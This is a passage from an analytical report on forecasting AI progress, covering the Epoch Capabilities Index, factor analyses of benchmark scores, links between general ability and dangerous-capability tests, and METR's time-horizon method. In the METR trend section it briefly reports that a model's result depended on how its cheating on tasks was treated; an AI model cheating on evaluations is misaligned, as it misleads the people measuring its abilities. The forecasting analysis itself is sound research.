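| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
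| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

Astra's value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which also puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The average gain from o1-mini to Astra is about 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The pace varied between records. The top score rose six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, then about four in the next four months.

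Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October 2026 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166, level with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had therefore gained two points since Lee's analysis, and Astra must have risen slightly too, because it was still ahead. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities together, so a model's value can change when other models get new scores, as well as when the method changes.

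A shift of two points equals nearly two months of progress at the current rate. Combining one model's value from an old edition of the index with another model's value from a new edition can therefore create or hide a small change in pace. Forecasters can avoid this by taking every value in a trend from the same edition, or by using the public code to refit the whole series.

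## One general ability or several

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they do across 17 benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

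If these correlations come from one underlying ability, a forecaster can extrapolate that ability and work out the expected score on any suite, including one that tests dangerous capabilities. But the forecast could fail as soon as developers change their priorities if the correlations come from separate abilities that developers have improved together.

### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for shared patterns in a table of models and benchmarks. Here is a small invented example.

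| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| E | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this table, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, so the first component weights all three benchmarks equally and ranks the models by their average rescaled score.

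When K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains a share (1+(K−1)r)/K of the total variance. For three benchmarks with r = 0.7, that share is 80 percent. With the same correlation, it would be 85 percent for two benchmarks and 71.5 percent for 20, so shares from tables with different numbers of benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. In the single-factor model that *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out, a result equals λg + ε, where g is the model's general ability, λ is the loading (how strongly the result depends on g), and ε is everything else. In the invented table, λ² is 0.7 for each benchmark, so the general factor explains 70 percent of the variance. PCA gives a higher figure because its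 first component also absorbs some of the benchmark-specific variation.

The high overall share comes entirely from models D and E, which are better at everything, so either figure can look like stronger evidence for a single ability than it is. Models A, B and C have the same average but quite different strengths, and among those three every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of −0.5. If D and E are newer, the result mostly reflects when the models were released. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of the same problem in real data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

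### How strong is the general factor?

Most analyses of real scores find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 percent, but up to three were larger than random data of the same size would produce. This comparison, called parallel analysis, is a common way to decide how many factors to keep.

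*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested how much of the pattern comes from newer models being better. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical of human intelligence tests. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77 percent, so models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark tended to be unusually good on the others too.

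Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to show that specialisation is growing, though the drop could be a sign of it. A table with four models has at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

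Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.47). When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds and included model size in the analysis, two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 percent, replaced the dominant one.

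Kearns attributes the improvement to treating size separately. But a version that used log-odds and left size out gave almost the same split (41 and 37 percent), so the conversion to log-odds seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on the transform, as the apparent pace of progress did in the earlier examples.

### "Claudiness" and the four-axis index

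In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second component was only borderline significant, but it had a clear pattern, with positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software over many steps and negative weights on vision benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

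Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the errors of their single-ability fit. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the large general component. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record on FrontierMath Tier 4. Secondary components like this one are risky to extrapolate because they may reflect the priorities of a particular year.

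A version of the index with four ability axes appeared in 2026, with groups of people included as test-takers. People score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so one ability scale can't rank both correctly. The four-axis version predicts a score as

score = c + (1 − c)·σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

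Here c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each a is the benchmark's weight on one of the test-taker's four abilities θ. The four fitted abilities correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering benchmarks.

Separating the abilities changes the forecasts considerably. By the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists at agentic work, and still below experts at abstract puzzles. Extending the trends suggested that models would pass committees of experts at agentic work in mid-2027 and the top human performers at puzzles in mid-2028, whereas a single index would give one date for both.

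Estimating four abilities requires much more data than estimating one. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months and others by years. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, but this comparison included the human results, which a single axis fits especially badly.

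### How the general axis turns

Suppose models have two skills, knowledge and agentic work, which improve by 0.5 and 2 units a year. One mix of benchmarks gives knowledge 80 percent of the weight, and a newer mix gives it 30 percent. The last column shows an index that switches from the old mix to the new one after year 2, with the two parts joined so that the level doesn't jump.

| Year | Knowledge | Agentic work | Old mix (80:20) | New mix (30:70) | Index that changes mix |
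|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.10 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.4 | 4.65 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.20 | 4.70 |

The growth of the index almost doubles, from 0.80 to 1.55 a year, although neither skill has sped up, because the general axis has turned towards the skill that was improving faster. Such a turn can also reverse a ranking. A model with 3 units of knowledge and 1 of agentic skill beats a model with the reverse by 2.6 to 1.4 on the old mix, but loses to it by 2.4 to 1.6 on the new one.

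The Epoch Capabilities Index can shift in the same way, even though it does not average benchmarks with fixed weights, because its estimates for new models depend mostly on new, harder benchmarks. This is one possible explanation for the acceleration Epoch AI measured in 2024. Forecasters can test for this effect by refitting the trend on benchmarks that cover the same skills throughout.

Krakauer measured much smaller turns. As Krakauer added models in order of release, the first component of four benchmarks never turned by more than 0.57 degrees at a time. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. In the two-skill example, a turn of that size would change equal weights to about 44:56 and raise measured growth by 7 percent. But Krakauer kept each set of benchmarks fixed while adding models, so these figures don't measure the effect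 of changing the benchmarks.

### Using components to forecast other scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed observational scaling laws in 2024 to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Forecasts from training compute had trouble combining model families, because some developers get more ability from the same amount of compute. The method replaces compute with a short list of component scores, S:

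S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f

log-odds of the target score = β·S + α

In the first equation, abilities rise with the logarithm of compute C. The rate θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families. The second equation uses the same β and α for every family, so an analyst who knows S doesn't need to know a model's compute.

Ruan and his co-authors calculated the components from the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three about 97 percent. To test the method, they fitted β and α on weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. On two suites of agentic tasks, they held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores accurately from models that scored more than ten points lower. They also published some formulas in advance, and the predictions held up on new models, including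 Llama 3.1 405B.

These results are encouraging, but the method needs GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks before it can predict GPT-4's agentic score. To predict the agentic score of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict its components. Because Ruan's components are weighted sums of raw scores, they also stop rising once the underlying benchmarks saturate.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the missing step by fitting a straight line from release date to a general score, then an S-curve from that score to the target benchmark. As the general score, they tried both the first component and Elo ratings based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They repeatedly fitted the method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

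| Forecast from | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

The figures are typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points. Using the first component as an intermediate step reduced the error of predictions from release date by about a third. But there were few frontier models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

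Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast that the best agents would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The record just before OpenAI's February audit was 80.9 percent, so the forecast was about six points too high. Part of the error may come from their S-curve, which rose to 100 percent and did not allow for the faulty tasks that OpenAI later reported.

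Kearns tested Ruan's method on harder extrapolations by leaving out one BIG-Bench Hard task at a time, fitting its lowest 80 percent of scores and predicting the rest. On the log-odds scale, the mean squared error was 1.47 with components and 3.56 with model size alone. An error of 1.47 is still large, because its square root, 1.2 log-odds, is enough to turn a true score of 50 percent into a forecast of 77 percent. Two of the 19 tasks accounted for more than half of the total error, so a method that works well on average can still fail badly on the task being forecast. Kearns's own method had an error of 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

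*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method for filling in missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but it recommends Ruan's approach for predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone.

### Does general ability predict dangerous capabilities?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general ability with their results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It measured general ability as the first principal component of scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. Among chat models, the rank correlation between this general score and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these as negative correlations because it counts a low WMDP score as safer.) Squaring the correlations gives 0.66 to 0.77, so general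 ability accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in the models' ranks.

The relationship is strong, but it concerns knowledge. A model can answer questions about dangerous biology without being able to guide someone through laboratory work. The models are also old, and they differ widely in ability, which tends to raise correlations.

For autonomy, Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. But the predicted horizon is very sensitive to small errors in ability. In their formula, it doubles with an increase of 0.2 units, about the spread of the ten best models at the time.

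Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 models would score 55 to 66 percent on Cybench, a suite of hacking challenges, depending on how much effort testers put into the software around the model. The forecast assumed that the past relationship between Elo and hacking performance would continue.

Refusal training is one of several ways developers can break that relationship, since refusals lower the recorded score. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses WMDP partly because its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. On tests that do provoke refusals, general ability predicts scores poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' willingness to take dangerous actions was largely unrelated to their Elo ratings. In the biology tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores, and reasoning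 models' scores were inconsistent. A forecaster who fits dangerous-capability scores to general ability could therefore mistake a change in refusal policy for a change in skill.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data can reduce a model's actual ability in one area while barely affecting its general score. If the next developer includes that material, a forecast based on filtered models will be too low. Targeted training can instead give a model far more skill in one field than is typical for its general score. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may receive low index values despite being very capable in their own field.

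The cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra may be an example. Astra is four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, but its lead in log-odds is 1.8 on SRE-Bench and 2.4 on the newer version of ExploitBench. A four-point gap would produce those leads only if the suites had slopes of 0.45 and 0.6 log-odds per point, roughly two and three times as steep as ARC-AGI's. The suites may be that steep, or errors in the index may hide a larger gap in general ability. Either way, a forecaster who assumed a typical slope would have badly underestimated the improvement.

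### Which trend to extrapolate

A forecaster can extrapolate general ability and convert it into a score on a dangerous-capability suite, or extrapolate the suite's own results. Far more data is available on general ability. *FUSE* (2026) describes existing dangerous-capability results as specific to one developer, limited to a single capability, or too separate to combine into one profile. A trend on a single dangerous-capability suite may therefore rest on only a few models.

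Suppose a forecaster has cyber suite scores for four models released six months apart, and general ability estimates for twelve models released three months apart. Both sets end on the same release date, and the points in each scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. For a straight-line forecast of cyber ability one year after the last release, the standard error is 0.82 using the cyber scores and 0.42 using general ability. The second figure assumes the forecaster knows exactly how to convert general ability into cyber ability.

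The general trend is more precise, but an error in the conversion can outweigh that. If developers start training specifically for hacking and this adds 1 log-odds to cyber scores, the general forecast will be 1 log-odds too low on average, and adding more ordinary benchmarks won't help. In this example, the general trend gives the smaller typical error only if the conversion is off by less than about 0.7 log-odds, or 17 percentage points for a model that would otherwise score 50 percent. The cyber suite's own trend includes the effects of targeted training, but only once models with that training have been tested on it. That trend is also more exposed to saturation, leaked answers and changes in refusals.

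Forecasters can use both kinds of data by predicting each model's dangerous-capability score from its general ability and tracking the errors over time. If the errors stay small and show no trend, the larger general dataset is worth using. If recent models keep scoring higher than predicted, forecasters should give more weight to the dangerous-capability suite, even though its trend is noisier.

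## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The scales so far estimate task difficulty from the models' own results. Forecasters can instead measure it by timing people on the same tasks. METR does this to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

Measuring difficulty by human working time avoids several of the problems with item response theory. An item that no model has passed can still be given a difficulty, as long as a person can do it. A new suite can join an old one without any shared models, because both measure difficulty in the same unit of time, which people also understand. But the forecaster has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models.

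### From pass rates to hours

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β·(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI model's 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by item.

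Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β, which averaged about 0.6 on METR's original suite. A model with that slope passes 50 percent of tasks at its horizon, 35 percent of tasks twice as long and 23 percent of tasks four times as long. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(ln 2/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.16, or about 2 hours 25 minutes. The exponent is (ln 2)/β because METR measures β per doubling. In a version with natural logarithms, the exponent is 1/β. A forecaster who used METR's 0.6 in that version would get 1 hour 11 minutes, less than half the correct value.

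The formula also gives a 99 percent horizon of 3.6 minutes, but in a January 2026 note METR warns against fitting such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

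### How METR times the tasks

METR combined three collections of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as completing a word of code. HCAST supplied 97 longer software tasks, such as setting up a web server. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

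Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was becoming too short for the best models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, leaving 228 tasks in total.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times these tasks. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 2, 4 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 4.7. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise its task lengths by about 25 percent. It also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. This tends to shorten the recorded task lengths, since someone who gives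 up after ten hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

The choice of average hardly affects the trend. If every task length is 25 percent too short, every horizon is also 25 percent too short, and the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the doubling time. Suppose tasks listed at 16 hours really take 8, while tasks listed at one hour really take one. If a model family's horizon seems to rise from one hour to 16 in 16 months, it has really doubled three times instead of four, so the doubling time is 5.3 months instead of 4.

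METR can't rule out such an error, because most of its longer tasks have no human timings. It used an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the 228 tasks, compared with about 14 percent of the original 170. The people it did time may also be unrepresentative. Witkin calls them a very small and biased sample of METR's peers in *Against the METR graph*, and METR accepts that top engineers would be faster.

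### The trend since 2019

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The first five horizons below come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

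| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculates from the January data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

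The suite then had too few tasks hard enough for new models. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and in June METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In September, METR relied on five separate tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The table's figure for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. That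 matches the tenfold yearly growth in the January data. But Astra's figure is second-hand and comes from a changed task suite, so it's risky to calculate a growth rate from the last two rows of the table.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

### Does each doubling add the same difficulty?

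METR's formula assumes that AI difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two is as big a step as from one day to two. Liu and colleagues tested this in *BRIDGE* by estimating the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' passes and failures alone, then comparing the estimates with the human times. A straight line explained 81 percent of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then used this line to convert the best models' abilities into time horizons, which doubled about every six months.

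A straight line fits well overall, but the tasks range from about a second to many hours, so it can still be wrong for a long stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch when they fitted a flexible curve instead to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose with working time for tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, although much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

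Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the stretch were completely flat, a tiny gain in ability would raise the horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the original rate.

METR's published trend is less distorted than this suggests, because its straight line averages over the flat stretch. After rescaling, METR-style horizons were almost identical to Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability. METR's horizons may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. The concern for forecasters is that difficulty may not follow the same line for tasks that take weeks.

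### Tasks of equal length

The formula also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard and attributes any differences in success between them to chance. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that it makes little sense to call Roald Amundsen's voyage through the Northwest Passage three-fifths as hard as Claude Shannon's discovery of information theory because the first took about three years and the second about five. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty.

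METR's own data show that task length leaves out much of what determines whether a model succeeds. If only length and luck mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a task near its horizon would often give mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, in that case, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent, so a model can usually either do a particular task or not.

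Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length change what an 80 percent horizon means. Suppose a model's success on tasks of known difficulty has a slope of 1 per doubling, but the difficulty of tasks of the same length varies with a standard deviation of two doublings. Averaging over the tasks flattens the slope to about 0.65, which lowers the 80 percent horizon from 38 to 23 percent of the 50 percent horizon. The model's reliability on each task is unchanged. It passes some tasks at the 80 percent horizon almost every time and others almost never, so running it again on a failed task may not help.

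AI success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. These tasks may also differ in length, which would explain part of the gap.

OpenAI also groups its research tasks by estimated human time, which allows a rough comparison with METR's horizons. The last two columns show the results of fitting METR's formula to the two success rates in each row, with each group placed at the geometric midpoint of its time range.

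| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, but is still far below a working week. The 80 percent horizon barely moves because the slope has flattened. These are extrapolations from only two groups of tasks, so the values in minutes are very uncertain. The results fit with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research task that AI can do. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

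### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in science questions, contest mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer tasks that require reading a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. In a later note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

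For many benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. It assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. This estimate can be far off when scores are high. If a model passes 90 percent of a suite of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 12.7 hours with a slope of 0.6 but only 3.6 hours with a slope of 1.2. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true slope is much higher than 0.6, the assumption overstated how fast horizons grew.

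In some domains, task length hardly predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more reasoning steps. The price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, also failed to predict o1's success. METR considers a time horizon meaningless if most models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

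### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a reason why longer tasks are harder. Suppose a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If it gets through one hour of work 90 percent of the time, it gets through two hours 81 percent of the time and ten hours 35 percent of the time. Success then falls exponentially with length:

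P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 percent horizon h acts like a half-life, in that the chance of success halves with each additional h of task length. Here is how this curve compares with METR's for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Task length, METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Task length, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 57 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
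| 80% | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 60 hours | 28 hours |

The curves differ most on tasks far beyond the horizon. For a 120-hour task, METR's curve gives a 12 percent chance of success and the constant-risk curve gives 0.1 percent. This gap matters a lot for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

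A model with a constant risk of failure has no adjustable slope. On short tasks, its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, which corresponds to a slope of 0.69, and the curve gets steeper as tasks get longer. METR's average slope of 0.6 is therefore too shallow for a single constant risk. But if the risk varies between tasks and follows an exponential distribution, average success on tasks of length t is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the length at which average success is 50%. This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.69. The logistic curve could therefore arise from a mixture of exponential curves, much as Schaeffer and colleagues' exponential curves for single problems average to a power law.

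The high share of unanimous results suggests that most failures aren't random slips. A longer task may be more likely to contain a step the model can't do, in which case the "risk per minute" measures how common such steps are.

### Cybersecurity horizons and hacking contests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applies time horizons to cybersecurity. As in METR's method, each task has a human working time, and the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. The institute first estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months and later revised this to 4.7 months. A horizon would take 32 months to grow from one hour to 16 hours at the first rate and about 19 months at the second. Newer models have exceeded both trends, so a forecaster who relied on either would have expected these abilities later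 than they arrived.

Human times for hacking tasks often come from contests. A challenge's first-solve time is how long the first successful team took, and in Cybench it ranges from under five minutes to over 24 hours. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these times from models' results, using the line they had fitted to METR's tasks. For 92 percent of the challenges that some model had solved, the prediction was between half and twice the real time, but the predictions explained only 45 percent of the variation. The researchers also tried asking Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions. The models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

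A first-solve time depends on who entered the contest. If individual teams' times typically vary by a factor of two around the median, the fastest of ten teams would take about a third of the median time, and the fastest of 100 about a sixth. The same challenge would appear half as long in the larger contest, so mixing contests of different sizes distorts a horizon. First-solve times are also shorter than the typical times METR uses, so the two need a correction before they can go on one scale.

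Testers can also count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, which shows progress even when no model can finish the attack. Suppose an attack has 30 equally difficult steps in a fixed order and ends at the first failure. In the table below, the chance of failing a step halves from each row to the next.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
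|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 95% | 14.9 | 21% |
| 97.5% | 20.8 | 47% |
| 98.75% | 24.8 | 69% |

The average number of steps is informative from the start, but it flattens near 30 just as a pass rate flattens near 100 percent. Real steps also differ in difficulty. If step 12 is very hard, new models will keep stopping there for a long time, and the first one to get past it may complete many easy steps at once. A forecaster could reduce this problem by assigning each step the time it takes a human and adding up the times for the steps a model completes.

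Contests often award more points for harder challenges, and testers can use those points as weights. Suppose a suite has ten challenges worth 100 points each and two worth 500. A model that solves only the ten easier ones has a pass rate of 83 percent but earns 50 percent of the points, which leaves more room to show progress. But the score then depends heavily on two challenges. By the usual calculation of effective sample size, the 12 challenges are equivalent to only about seven equally weighted ones. The points also reflect the organisers' judgement of what is hard for people, so a weighted score makes the same assumption as a time horizon, but its unit is less clear than an hour.

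## How modelling choices move time horizons

A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure one well only if its suite includes tasks too long for the model, because failures on those tasks rule out a much longer horizon. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability.

The suite has the fewest tasks at the lengths that now determine those limits. In a March 2026 note, METR groups the roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families, and none of the tasks takes people more than 30 hours. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But in its February progress report, METR already described the larger suite as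 nearly saturated.

Because the suite has so few long tasks, a strong model's estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve METR fits and on which tasks happen to be included. The March note tests how much these two factors affect the estimate.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR fits each model's horizon and slope by maximum likelihood. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope. This technique, regularisation, commonly keeps estimates from becoming extreme, but here it pulled slopes towards zero for no good reason, and METR calls it a mistake.

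The penalty made every curve shallower than the data implied, tilting it around the middle of the data. This lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models, whose curves fall to 50 percent among the longest tasks, and shortened those of weak models, whose curves reach 50 percent among the short tasks. The 80 percent horizons generally fell for all models.

Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. Earlier models' 50 percent horizons changed less, so the mistake had also made growth look slightly too fast. The doubling time of 3.6 months is based on January data that predate the correction.

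### How better results can lower a horizon

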